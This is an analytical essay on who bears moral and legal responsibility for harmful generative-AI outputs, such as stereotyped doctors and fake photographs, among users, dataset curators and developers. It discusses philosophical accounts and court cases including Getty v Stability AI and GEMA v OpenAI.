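Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel adapted value-sensitive design to AI in *Mapping Value Sensitive Design onto AI for Social Good Principles* (2021). They point out that people may not understand what a machine-learning system has learned, and that a system that keeps adapting can lose the values its designers built in. They therefore add principles for AI, such as explicability, from which designers can derive specific requirements. They also distinguish values that a design should respect, to avoid harm, from those it should promote. They extend the design process over the system's whole life, so that developers monitor its effects and redesign it when necessary.

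Monitoring works best for a hosted product, because the developer can see how people use it, receive complaints and replace the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do none of this for their copies. Friedman and Hendry describe a team that added privacy terms to the open-source licence for a location-aware device, so that later developers would have to keep its commitments. A licence for an image model can also forbid certain uses, but the developer often won't know when somebody breaks it.

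A large developer could afford to consult people on the scale of Kiden and colleagues' study. At 39 pictures and three evaluators per country, covering all 193 UN member states would take about 7,500 pictures and 580 people. But this would test only 13 prompts in one language on one version of a model, and three people would represent each country.

Such a study is most useful for questions whose answers don't depend on how people will use the picture. Ethiopians can tell a developer whether a generated *jebena* (coffee pot) looks like a real one. People can also say whether they would object to a curator labelling their photographs by race, and a community can ask developers not to depict it at all.

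Consultation works less well for defaults, because the same picture can suit one purpose and not another. The idealised Switzerland that didn't offend the Swiss group might work on a tourist poster but mislead readers of a news report. No group can approve a picture of a doctor for every leaflet, film and joke that might use it. A developer can ask people which defaults they find harmful and make the rest easy for users to change, but it shouldn't treat the answers as approval for every later use.

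The question is much easier to manage when someone builds a product for a particular purpose. A hospital that uses an image model to illustrate its leaflets knows its staff, its patients and what the pictures are for. It can ask staff and patients who should appear as a doctor, and change the prompts or choose another model if the pictures are wrong. The hospital is in a better position to ask than the model's developer, although it can't change the captions from which the model learned the word "doctor".

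## Moral responsibility among developers, curators and users

Suppose the hospital consults its staff and patients, and its image model still draws a man every time someone asks for a doctor. People who ask who is responsible may mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility overlaps with causality, blameworthiness, legal liability and the duties that come with a role.

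Responsibility for a flaw in a generated picture involves four questions that can have different answers: who caused it, who deserves blame for it, who has to put it right, and who has to prevent the next one. A photographer whose portrait of a male doctor ended up in the training data helped to cause the model's tendency to show doctors as men but did nothing wrong. A company may owe a customer a refund for a fault that nobody could have foreseen. An engineer who joins the developer after the model's release bears no blame for a flaw already in the model but may have a duty to fix it.

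Philosophers disagree about how to divide responsibility, and three outputs bring out the differences:

- A model draws a man whenever a user asks for "a doctor".
- A user asks for a historical scene, and an instruction that the user can't see adds people who could not have been there, as happened with Gemini in 2024.
- A user asks for a picture of a real politician taking a bribe, knowing that it never happened, and posts it as a genuine photograph.

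### Control and knowledge

Blame usually requires control and knowledge. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between suitable alternatives. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) treats ignorance and compulsion as excuses, so people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and neither excuse applies.

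Thompson limits the excuses of ignorance and lack of choice. Ignorance doesn't excuse people who chose not to know or who neglected to find out. Executives are responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. When officials say they had no choice, they usually mean that they disliked all their options, and they remain responsible for the one they picked. Thompson's example is a government regulator that may have had to allow risky deep-water drilling but could still have made the oil companies spend more on safety.

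Thompson writes about large organisations, but his conditions also fit the people who shape a generated picture.

| Party | What they control | What they can know |
|---|---|---|
| User | The prompt, and what happens to the picture afterwards | The purpose of the picture, but only a few of the model's outputs |
| Curator | Which pictures and captions enter the dataset | Who and what appears in the dataset, but not every later use |
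| Developer | Training, tuning, defaults, filters and release | How the model responds to thousands of prompts, but not every user's purpose |

The developer of the model that draws only male doctors can't claim ignorance. If the model drew men and women equally often, twenty pictures in a row would all show men about once in a million tries (0.5²⁰), so even a small test would reveal the pattern. A hospital that makes twenty pictures for a series of leaflets could also notice it, but a patient who makes one picture could not.

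Pressure to release a product quickly is a weak excuse. When OpenAI chose a less effective way of rewording DALL·E 3's prompts, partly for speed, it made a trade-off it could have made differently. An individual engineer whose manager refuses to delay the release has a better excuse than the company.

### Is the user responsible because the model is a tool?

Matthias describes the traditional rule for machines, under which the operator is responsible for what a machine does while it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. If someone burns down their house with an ordinary candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The rule is fair because operators know from a manual, or from common knowledge in the case of candles, what to expect, and this knowledge gives them control.

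This position is most convincing in the case of the politician's bribe. The user decided what the picture should show, knew it was false and presented it as real. The developer couldn't know what the user intended, and the same picture might have been harmless on a film set. A developer held responsible for every use of its model might also refuse many requests for legitimate satire.

However, a candle does very few things, whereas a model has to fill in many features of a picture that the prompt leaves open. The word "doctor" fits both a man and a woman, so a model that always draws a man arguably works as specified. The traditional rule would then make the user responsible for the pattern, although the user lacks the control that justifies the rule. In the historical scene, the developer has even withheld part of the operating information.

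A defender of the tool view can answer that users see a picture before they publish it. A history teacher who recognises an error and still prints the picture in a worksheet does share responsibility, but a pupil who asks for the same picture to learn what Vikings looked like does not, because the pupil can't recognise the error.

Inspecting the output helps users even less when a model tends to depict doctors as men. Suppose a thousand clinics each use the model to make one leaflet, and every leaflet shows a male doctor. No clinic has published a wrong picture, and none can see the other 999 leaflets. Only the developer can easily find out that they all show men.

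Users tend to get the blame because they are closest to the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed whether the system had signaled a valve to close, but not whether the valve had closed. The valve stayed open, and much of the blame fell on the operators.

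The same risk arises when people ask users to catch a model's mistakes. In *Who is Responsible?*, a survey of research on generative AI, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose a Symmetric Responsibility Model. Under this proposal, developers answer for transparency and alignment (making a model behave as intended), while users answer for "Operational Integrity and Dissemination". The researchers want users to become "systemic guardrails" instead of passive consumers.

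It is fair to hold the person who posted the fake bribe responsible for spreading it. But users can't guard against an instruction they can't read or a pattern they can't see. They depend on the developer's transparency to carry out their own duties, so the two sets of duties are symmetric only in theory.

### Is the developer responsible because it can change the model?

Users can do a lot with careful prompts, but Germani and Spitale (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* that no prompt can fully compensate for biased or incomplete training data. They are writing about language models, but the point applies equally to images. A user who types "a woman doctor" may correct one picture, but everyone else who types "a doctor" will still get a man, and the developer can change that result for all of them.

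This is a good argument for giving the developer the duty to prevent the next such picture, but a developer can be able to fix a problem without being at fault for it. For example, a company that buys an old model may be the only one able to correct it, even though it made none of the original mistakes. The company can become blameworthy once it has seen a count of the doctors or has had enough time to make one.

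The developer meets every condition for blame in the case of the historical scene. It wrote the instruction, could have tested it, and kept it from the user. The developer might answer that it wanted to make the model fairer and never thought of Vikings. Good intentions make the mistake less serious, but by Thompson's standard the developer can be blamed without having foreseen that particular case, because it should have expected that some prompts would imply who belonged in the picture without saying so.

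By the same standard, the developer bears some responsibility for the fake bribe. A developer can't know the purpose of each request, but it can foresee that some users will ask for damaging pictures of real people. Reasonable precautions might include blocking certain requests and acting on complaints. A developer that takes no precautions shares the blame with the user, but if it takes them and a determined user gets around them, most of the blame belongs to the user.

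Developers can sometimes also offer the excuse that a competitor's model would have produced the same picture. Thompson rejects this because if it excused one company, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible for something they all would have done. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary without the alternatives.

People other than the developer can change a model if they can download and retrain it. The developer can't recall a copy once a user has removed its safeguards, so the developer's main chance to prevent harm comes before release. Whoever republishes a modified model takes on a developer's responsibility for the changes.

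### Many hands

Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, an article from 1980, gave the problem of many hands its name. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made it the first of four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. She and her co-authors Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) returned to all four in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, this time for machine learning. Each has a counterpart in image generation:

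| Barrier | What it means | Example from image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Many people contribute to an outcome | Web authors, curators, raters and developers all influence how a doctor looks |
| "Bugs" | Developers treat errors as unavoidable | A developer dismisses the inaccurate historical scene as something AI just does |
| Computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine as if it were a moral agent | A user posts the fake bribe and says the AI made it |
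| Ownership without liability | A company owns a system but avoids answering for it | A developer sells access to a model, and its terms make users responsible for every output |

Users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, have run into the first of these barriers. Anyone can write a character description, the company's language model produces the character's replies, and other users steer the conversation. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied 2,078 Reddit posts from communities that discuss the service. Some people blamed the company for unpleasant replies. Others blamed the character's creator for not knowing how to use the tools, or asked the user what they had done to make the character behave that way. Some creators added disclaimers to their characters' greetings because they couldn't fully control what would follow.

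Kieserman and colleagues contrast Character.AI, whose own model generates the text that may cause harm, with fan fiction websites, which host stories that people have written. Image generators also produce the content themselves, so a company that runs one can't describe itself as merely a host for its users' pictures.

One response to the problem of many hands is to divide responsibility by what each party contributed. Germani and Spitale argue that developers, institutions, users and whole societies influence outputs in different ways, and that each party's responsibilities should follow from its form of influence. They also insist that spreading responsibility doesn't dilute it. In their example, a user tells a language model to "demonstrate" that a medical treatment works and presents the answer as an objective summary. Even if the developer's model invented references and an institution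 failed to check the result, the user remains responsible for the deceptive framing.

Contributions don't simply add up, so they are hard to express as percentages. In the earlier example of 100 doctors, the imbalance in the photographs and the uneven captions both raised the share of men among photographs captioned just "doctor". The table shows what that share would have been without one or both of these imbalances.

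| Photographs | Captions name sex equally often | Captions name sex unequally often |
|---|---|---|
| 50 men, 50 women | 50% men | 73% men |
| 70 men, 30 women | 70% men | 86% men |

Starting from an even split, the uneven captions add 23 percentage points if counted before the photographs and 16 if counted after. The photographs add 20 if counted first and 13 if counted second. Averaging the two orders gives about 20 points to the captions and 17 to the photographs, but this average is an accounting convention and does not measure guilt. The people who wrote the captions for the web had no idea that anyone would train an image model on them, so they may bear no blame for their 20 points. Dividing by contribution is more useful for deciding who should do what next, because it shows which changes would make a difference.

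Thompson suggests describing the outcome more precisely before looking for someone to blame. The fact that image models stereotype doctors has thousands of causes, but far fewer explain why a team released a particular version without measuring how often it stereotyped doctors, and somebody at the company approved that release. He also warns against holding only the organisation responsible, since this treats all its members alike, whatever they did.

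Even so, Thompson accepts that the blame individuals fairly deserve may add up to less than the harm. A caption writer's habit, an engineer's shortcut and a manager's deadline can each be a small fault, but together they can affect millions of pictures. He therefore proposes assigning particular people to watch for and correct faults in how an organisation works, so that it is clear whom to blame if they fail to act.

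These overseers need independence and detailed knowledge, which are hard to combine. A developer's own staff know how its hidden instructions work, but their jobs may depend on releasing the product. An outside auditor is freer to object but depends on the company for information. Thompson admits that his solution to the problem of many hands adds more people, though each has a clearer task.

Looking ahead doesn't remove the need to examine past mistakes. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and Thompson thinks this made its report a poorer guide for later decision makers. Similarly, if a developer says only that its tuning went wrong, nobody can tell whether the cause was a careless instruction or a missing test.

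### Could nobody be fully responsible?

Matthias argues that machines that learn can leave a responsibility gap. In one of his examples, a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can answer that nobody could have predicted this, because the system has changed its own settings since it left the factory. The people who run the building didn't choose the settings either.

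The example rests on an account of how programmers lose control. Someone who writes a program line by line can find and correct any error, but someone who trains a neural network can't read what it has learned from its weights and has to test it from outside. If the machine also keeps learning while people use it, earlier tests may no longer describe its behaviour. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame anyone for some of what such machines do. Society can either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

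Part of this account applies to an image model, since nobody chose the weights that make it draw doctors as men. But a model such as Stable Diffusion doesn't keep learning as people use it. A given version will draw doctors in the same proportions next month as today, so the developer's tests remain valid until someone changes the model or its settings.

Matthias anticipates the reply that developers can at least know a machine's average behaviour. He says in a note that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors can still occur, and the figure doesn't help settle who is responsible. He has a point about the executive's missed meeting, which was a single event. A model that draws only male doctors is different, because its fault is a statistical pattern that the developer can find with statistics.

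The gap is more plausible for rare, isolated failures, such as a harmless prompt that produces an offensive picture once in 100,000 attempts. The developer may know that a few such pictures will appear but not which prompts will cause them. Even then, it has some control over how often they appear and which kinds of error are more common. Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. He thinks they did the best they could, and they may have, but they made a choice that they could explain and patients could question. OpenAI made a similar choice when it set its data filters to catch nearly all harmful pictures, even though this meant removing harmless ones too.

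The other two outputs leave little room for a responsibility gap. A person wrote the hidden instruction for the historical scene, even if nobody could predict exactly what the model would do with it. The user who posted the fake picture of a bribe knew what it showed and why it was false.

Victims can still get help when nobody is to blame. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the long signal delay. Nobody deserves blame, so society bears the cost, as it often does through taxes and insurance. A fund that developers pay into could likewise compensate people harmed by rare errors.

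Matthias has since put more emphasis on corporate power. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thinks closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. If so, part of the gap exists because some companies could answer for their systems but nobody makes them, which has little to do with how machines learn.

### Less credit for good pictures than blame for bad ones

Responsibility covers praise as well as blame. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes an influential argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) that generative AI creates an asymmetry between praise and blame. People who write with a language model's help can be blamed if the text is bad, but they don't deserve matching praise if it is good. If this is right, people who rely more on such help risk more blame and can earn less praise.

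The asymmetry makes sense because people usually earn praise for skill, effort or judgement, whereas carelessness is enough for blame. Typing "a beautiful portrait of a doctor" requires little skill, effort or judgement. A user who posts the fake bribe deserves blame for deceiving people even if making it took five seconds.

This asymmetry between credit and blame also occurs without AI, though it may seem unfair because the user had the same influence over both pictures. A newspaper editor gets little credit for the composition of a freelancer's excellent photograph but deserves blame for printing a faked one without checking. The asymmetry shrinks as users do more of the work. An artist who plans a scene, corrects it part by part and rejects dozens of versions earns more credit than someone who keeps the first result.

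The argument does not support blaming users for things they could neither control nor notice. A patient who asks for one picture of a doctor deserves neither credit for the lighting nor blame for the model's tendency to draw doctors as men.

Developers can be tempted to do the reverse, advertising a model's best pictures as their own achievement and describing the worst as misuse. They may be right that the fake bribe is misuse. But a developer that takes credit for the attractive lighting its tuning adds to a picture of a doctor can't treat the doctor's sex as purely the user's responsibility, because its training and defaults influenced that too.

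### Whom the public expects to act

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, asked 960 people in the United States who should address the potential harms of generative AI. Participants answered in their own words and could name more than one group.

| Who should act | Share of participants who named them |
|---|---|
| Government and regulators | 48.9% |
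| AI companies | 46.7% |
| End users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

About 29.5% of participants wanted several groups to work together. Participants often thought that companies were best placed to act because they had built the systems, but that governments would have to make them do it. Some said users should check what a model produces, and some of those added that users need better information first.

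These answers concern prevention, so they don't show whom people blame for past harm. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people mostly blamed developers or users for harm from algorithms, and another in which Americans gave governments and individuals more responsibility for governing AI than they gave corporations. The sample behind these answers was also unusual, since 93% of participants already used generative AI. The researchers don't claim that it represents the country.

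Participants often mentioned false or poor outputs, which users can see for themselves, but rarely mentioned how developers collect and use data. They might have given curators or developers a larger role if they had known more about that work, though the study didn't test this.

Even experts can find it hard to tell from an output what went wrong. In one of the study's scenarios, a student asks a chatbot for a male doctor, but it keeps describing a woman. At least three of the four specialists in responsible AI who reviewed the scenario chose a different type of failure from the one the researchers had in mind. Public opinion is therefore better evidence of whom people trust or expect to act than of who caused a particular result.

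### Where the positions agree and where they part

| Position | The doctor is always a man | A hidden instruction makes a historical scene inaccurate | A user requests and posts a fake bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is a tool | Users answer for the pictures they publish | The user answers for publishing an error they could have spotted | The user is to blame |
| The developer can change the model | The developer has to fix it, and is to blame if it doesn't | The developer is to blame | The developer shares the blame if it took no reasonable precautions |
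| Responsibility follows contribution | Mainly the developer and its curators | Almost entirely the developer | Mainly the user, with a share for missing safeguards |
| Nobody is fully responsible | Nobody is to blame for what nobody could predict | The developer answers for the instruction, but perhaps not for every effect | The user is to blame |

All four positions allow blaming the user for the fake bribe, though they differ on how much the developer should have done to prevent it. They mostly agree on the historical scene, because even the traditional rule for tools applies only when the operator knows what the machine will do. The person who posted the picture of the bribe should take it down and correct the record, and the developer should remove the faulty instruction and tell users what it did.

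These views differ most on the doctor example, but largely over who is to blame for past outputs. Someone who believes in a responsibility gap can still want the developer to count the doctors the model generates before the next release, and someone who sees the model as a tool can still expect its maker to warn users about a known flaw.

A disagreement about fairness remains. A developer might publish its count and keep the male doctors because it thinks a model should reflect its training data. Everyone would then know who made the decision, and critics would have to argue that it was wrong.

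### What a curator can fairly be asked to do

A curator outside the developer, such as LAION, contributes to what later models draw but does not control how others train or use them. It would be unfair to blame such a curator for the inaccurate historical scene, which came from the developer's hidden instruction. The curator is only slightly more connected to the fake image of the politician and the bribe. A model may be able to draw the politician's face because it was trained on the curator's pictures, but users can also supply a photograph.

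The curator has much more influence over the doctor, and some tasks are easiest, or only possible, while it still has the data. It can roughly count who appears in the dataset and publish the result along with its filtering rules. It should also record what each filter removed, because a developer who receives only the finished dataset can't see the missing pictures. The curator can do all of this without predicting what a developer will build.

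Some material is harmful whatever anyone builds with it. A curator should therefore screen a dataset for images of child sexual abuse before releasing it, and not knowing how others would use the data doesn't excuse a failure to do so. If a serious fault is found after release, the curator should correct the dataset and warn the developers it knows are using it. Those developers are then responsible for repairing their existing models.

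How much we can expect of a curator also depends on its knowledge and resources. It would be unreasonable to expect LAION's unpaid volunteers to inspect billions of pictures by hand. A sponsor that plans to build a product from the data should pay for more of the checking. But a curator that knowingly helps a team build a public image generator, as LAION did, should tell that team about any skew it has found.

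Many curators now work for the developer. An employee who labels pictures may have no more say over the finished product than an outside volunteer, and can fairly claim to be no more responsible for it. The company can't make that claim, because it decides both what goes into the data and how people may use the model.

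## How courts have divided responsibility

In a trade mark claim over a generated picture or text, liability depends on who used the mark; in a copyright claim, it depends on who copied the work. Judges have therefore had to decide whether an output is the act of the user who typed the prompt or of the company that supplied the model. Courts in London and Munich have both rejected the argument that it is the user's act alone, for different reasons.

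### Getty's watermarks

Getty Images had dropped much of its case against Stability AI by the end of their 2025 trial. Getty had no evidence that Stability trained Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said led to infringing pictures.

One of the remaining claims concerned watermarks. Picture agencies stamp their names on preview images to deter unpaid use and to show whom to pay. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated images with imitations of the watermarks of Getty Images and iStock, which Getty owns. British trade mark law applies to whoever uses a mark in the course of trade, so the High Court of Justice had to decide whether Stability or its users were using the marks.

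Getty showed that two ordinary phrases, neither of which mentions a watermark or an agency, could produce watermarks in Stable Diffusion's images. Prompts containing "vector art", a kind of digital illustration, produced iStock watermarks in versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Prompts containing "news photo" produced Getty Images watermarks in those versions and in 2.0 and 2.1.

Captions probably explain the connection. For the trial, Stability accepted that about 12.3 million of Getty's images were in the English part of LAION-5B. This is only about 0.5% of the 2.32 billion pairs, so a model that drew evenly on the whole dataset would rarely imitate Getty's watermarks. But Getty's websites contain many news photographs, and iStock offers many vector illustrations, so the agencies' share would be much higher among pictures captioned with these phrases. The probability of a watermark, p(a|c) in the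 earlier notation, can therefore be tiny under most prompts and large under a few. In October 2022, a user told Getty about a prompt that produced an iStock watermark in well over half of the pictures.

Most of Getty's other test prompts were captions copied from its own websites or lightly reworded. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, dismissed the results as contrived because nothing suggested that real users write such prompts. She accepted the two short phrases because people use them. One user had added "news photo" to a prompt to make a picture of Donald Trump in jail with version 1.5. Hany Farid, an expert witness for Getty, also testified that Midjourney users repeat stock phrases, such as the name of a camera lens, to get the look they want.

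The judge inferred from this and other evidence that at least one person in the United Kingdom had generated a watermark with each of the early versions. That was enough for the claim to proceed, because Stability had not argued that the court should ignore a trivial number of instances.

### What Stability's staff knew

Internal messages and emails showed that people at Stability had known about the watermarks since before the first release.

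| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2022, before release | A prompt engineer told colleagues that a watermark appeared in about one in 20 to 25 architectural pictures |
| September 2022 | A notification from Hugging Face told Stability's Emad Mostaque that prompts with "vector art" very often produced iStock watermarks |
| February 2023 | Support staff told a user that watermarks were an "unfortunate byproduct" of such a large dataset |
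| February 2023 | A participant in an internal chat wrote that watermarks were in half of the data for a model in training |
| March 2023 | Staff testing the XL model before its release kept seeing watermarks, and one considered them a reason not to launch it |

The judge used these messages mainly as evidence that watermarks had appeared, since a trade mark owner doesn't have to prove that the infringer knew of the infringement. The messages also help to classify the watermarks in the terms used earlier for scripts. Nobody at Stability wanted the watermarks, but after July 2022 they were a side effect that the company had noticed and accepted when it released the model.

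Stability then tried to remove the watermarks. It filtered watermarked images out of the training data for version 2.0, with only partial success. While it was developing XL, staff discussed a "watermark killer" that seemed to make the model add random furniture to its pictures. A later test version appeared to produce neither watermarks nor random furniture. The judge found no evidence that any real user had generated a watermark with the released XL model or with version 1.6, and she inferred that the filters had worked.

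This sequence is good evidence that Stability controlled the watermarks. Users could type "vector art" as before and get different results because Stability had changed the data. Users had much less success with their own remedies. One complained on Reddit in 2022 that watermarks kept appearing even after adding "watermark" to the negative prompt.

Unlike a lean towards male doctors, a watermark shows up in a single picture, and users complained within days of the first release.

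Nobody established how common the watermarks were. Stability held more than 243 million pictures made by users of DreamStudio, its image-generation website. Stability's lawyers said transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be extremely expensive, and Getty decided not to analyse them. Stability offered as evidence two experiments on version 2 of its model, using 1,000 and 525 prompts. Only one of the resulting pictures had visible traces of watermarks, but the judge did not accept that this ruled out watermarks in real use.

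She was right to be cautious, because small tests can miss rare events. If one picture in 100,000 had a watermark, a test of 1,000 pictures would find none 99% of the time. At the same rate, a collection of 243 million pictures would contain about 2,400 with watermarks.

### Why the judge rejected "the user is in control"

Stability relied on several decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union about online businesses. In one, advertisers had paid Google to show their advertisements when people searched for a competitor's trade mark. The court held that the advertisers were using the mark, while Google had only created the technical conditions for that use. In another, the court held that Amazon wasn't using a perfume's trade mark when it stored and dispatched the perfume for an outside seller without intending to sell it itself. According to these decisions, using a mark requires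 active behaviour and direct or indirect control over the act that constitutes the use.

Getty answered, and the judge agreed, that Stability had done much more than Google or Amazon because it had trained the model, could have filtered out the watermarked images, and had made available the model that produced the pictures carrying the marks.

Stability's barrister first argued that the user was completely in control. When the judge questioned this, he conceded that he had overstated it and that control was "nuanced". He also suggested to Farid that a more detailed prompt gives the user more control. Farid agreed up to a point, but said that users have no control over what the developer trained the model on or which filters it applies. If a model had never trained on pictures of dogs, a user could ask for a dog repeatedly and not get one. Farid contrasted prompting a model with painting in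 Photoshop, where the user places every pixel.

Stability's own witnesses described other ways the company affected the results. On its hosted services, one program checked prompts and another checked finished pictures. The system also looked for celebrity names and changed prompts where necessary to prevent realistic pictures of well-known people.

The judgment contains two arguments about control, and the second is stronger. The first is that Stability chose the data, trained the weights and supplied the software. This is true of every feature of every picture, so on its own it would make the developer answerable even for things the user had carefully specified. The second concerns only the watermark. Both sides agreed that no user would want one, because it spoils the picture. It was therefore hard to see how users could control when a watermark appeared, and the judge concluded that only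 Stability had any meaningful control over it.

The phrase "vector art" made a watermark far more likely, so Stability could argue that the user's words did affect the output. But users can't use this connection to get or avoid a watermark unless they know about it. Even then, they can avoid the phrase only by giving up a useful description of the picture they want.

### One model, two routes

For the first versions of Stable Diffusion, Stability's liability depended on how people had obtained the model. The academic researchers who designed the model had published versions 1.1 to 1.4 on their own Hugging Face and GitHub pages, under the name CompVis. The judge held that Stability was not directly liable for those releases. She held that it was responsible when people reached the same models through its own service for programmers or, for version 1.4, through DreamStudio, because by offering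 the models there it had taken responsibility for them, including their training data.

Two people could therefore type "vector art spaceship" into version 1.4 and get the same watermark, but Stability would be responsible only for the picture made with DreamStudio. The researchers were not defendants, so the court did not decide whether they were liable for the other picture.

The difference could affect many pictures. According to an estimate that Stability cited, its official channels had produced 690 million pictures by 2023, less than 5.5% of a possible 12.59 billion from all models based on Stable Diffusion, although many of the others came from models that other people had modified.

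Stability was responsible for version 2 and later models, even when users downloaded them, because it had trained them and released them under its own name. The judge accepted that Stability had less control over a downloaded copy, since users can change the code and train the model further. But Stability had still selected the data, trained the weights and written the code.

### Content the user wants and content nobody wants

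Stability also argued that users understand they are responsible for the pictures they request. It cited an earlier statement in the case by Getty's own barrister that users who prompt a model for images of child sexual abuse are the ones who commit the offence, not Stability. Stability saw no reason to apply a different rule to harmless prompts that happened to produce watermarks.

The judge replied that the barrister's statement was true but "not the full story". A watermark, unlike a violent or pornographic picture, may appear when the user has not tried to make one. She thought an average consumer's view of who was responsible might depend on whether they had deliberately sought the content. People who did not ask for or want a watermark are unlikely to think they alone are responsible for it.

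Stability argued more narrowly that anyone who used the phrase "news photo" would accept responsibility for the result, because its model cards described realistic pictures of current events as outside the model's intended scope. The judge disagreed because using a model outside its intended scope is different from misusing it. She also thought many DreamStudio users would not know about the restriction.

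These passages address the trade mark question of how consumers would understand a mark on a picture. The judge did not rule that developers are free of responsibility whenever a user wants the harmful content, and she had no need to, since Getty had dropped its claim about infringing pictures.

### A narrow win and an appeal

Getty won on only a few watermarks. Based on two example pictures, the judge found that iStock watermarks from the first versions of the model, as supplied through Stability's own services, infringed Getty's trade marks. For Getty Images watermarks, she relied on one picture of a Japanese temple garden made with version 2.1. The watermark in that picture was close enough to the real mark to confuse people, though not identical. Getty lost its claim that the watermarks had damaged or exploited its reputation.

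In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge described her findings as "both historic and extremely limited in scope". She could not tell how many similar watermarks users had generated, and she refused to award additional damages. She noted that Stability had already retired all the models concerned by the time she dealt with the consequences in December 2025.

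In the same ruling, she refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. She gave Getty permission to appeal on another point, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case, in November 2026.

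That appeal is about copyright and will not cover the trade mark findings (Popple and Acton, 2026). British law forbids importing or distributing something that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy" of a work. Getty argues that Stable Diffusion is such a copy because Stability would have infringed copyright if it had trained the model in the United Kingdom. The judge rejected this argument because the model does not store or reproduce the photographs and never has.

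The Court of Appeal's decision could still affect how responsibility is divided. If Getty wins, a company could be liable for bringing such a model into the UK, regardless of what users ask it to draw. If Getty loses, claims about training will have to be brought where the training took place, and UK claims will focus more on outputs.

### Song lyrics from a simple request

A week after the London judgment, a Munich court decided a case about a text model. GEMA, a German organisation that collects licence fees for songwriters, had found that ChatGPT could reproduce its members' lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that GEMA sued OpenAI over nine songs and won most of its case.

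The prompts were plain requests, such as one for the chorus of the pop song "Atemlos". OpenAI argued that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words, so it doesn't always give the same answer. The court was not persuaded, because a short request had produced text that closely matched the original. The judges concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics, even though they did not know exactly what OpenAI had trained it on. They found that OpenAI had copied the lyrics twice, once in the model and again in its answers.

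The court held OpenAI liable for the answers because OpenAI controlled the process. A user who "provoked" an output could take over that control, but a simple request was not enough.

This ruling goes further than the London judgment in one respect. Nobody using Stable Diffusion wanted a watermark, but someone who asks ChatGPT for the chorus of "Atemlos" wants the lyrics it provides, and that intention still didn't make the user solely responsible. A better explanation is that the user supplied only a title and the model supplied the words. Similarly, a shop that illegally copies a record at a customer's request still makes the copy, even though the customer knew what they wanted.

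Meese's account of the judgment does not specify exactly when a user counts as having provoked the output. Someone who typed in most of a verse and repeatedly told the model to continue it word for word would have a weaker case against OpenAI, because more of the text and effort would be their own. The London judge similarly disregarded prompts copied from Getty's captions, although her reason was that real users didn't write them. Under either approach, claimants have to test a model with prompts that ordinary people might use, and a developer can't defend itself merely by showing that a user had to enter a prompt.

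The two courts also differed on whether a model contains its training data. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion stored no copies of its photographs, while the Munich judges thought ChatGPT's model contained the lyrics because it could reproduce them. The evidence explains part of this difference, since a model can memorise one famous song without memorising most of its training data.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, to pay damages, and to disclose how far it had copied them and what it had earned from it. It could fine OpenAI up to €250,000 for each breach. It rejected GEMA's claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters had violated their personality rights. The judgment was not yet final when Meese wrote about it, and she thought OpenAI was very likely to appeal.

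### News articles fetched for an answer

A third case concerns material that a model looks up while answering. Google's Gemini can search the web and use what it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A Hungarian publisher of news websites, Like Company, sued Google in Budapest, alleging that Gemini had reproduced its articles in answers to users. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, among other questions, whether such an answer counts as copying by the chatbot's provider under EU law.

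Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, published his opinion on 3 November 2026. In his view, publishers have no monopoly on facts, so a chatbot is allowed to report that an election took place and who won (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He thinks the chatbot may infringe a publisher's rights if it gets round a paywall to reach an article, or if its answer reuses so much of the article's recognisable wording that the reader no longer needs the original. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) treats these as separate ways of breaking the law.

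Szpunar also considered whether the provider carries out these acts or merely lets users do so. In his view, the provider is responsible in either of two situations:

- The infringing use is inherent in the provider's business model.
- The provider has not taken suitable measures to counter it credibly and effectively.

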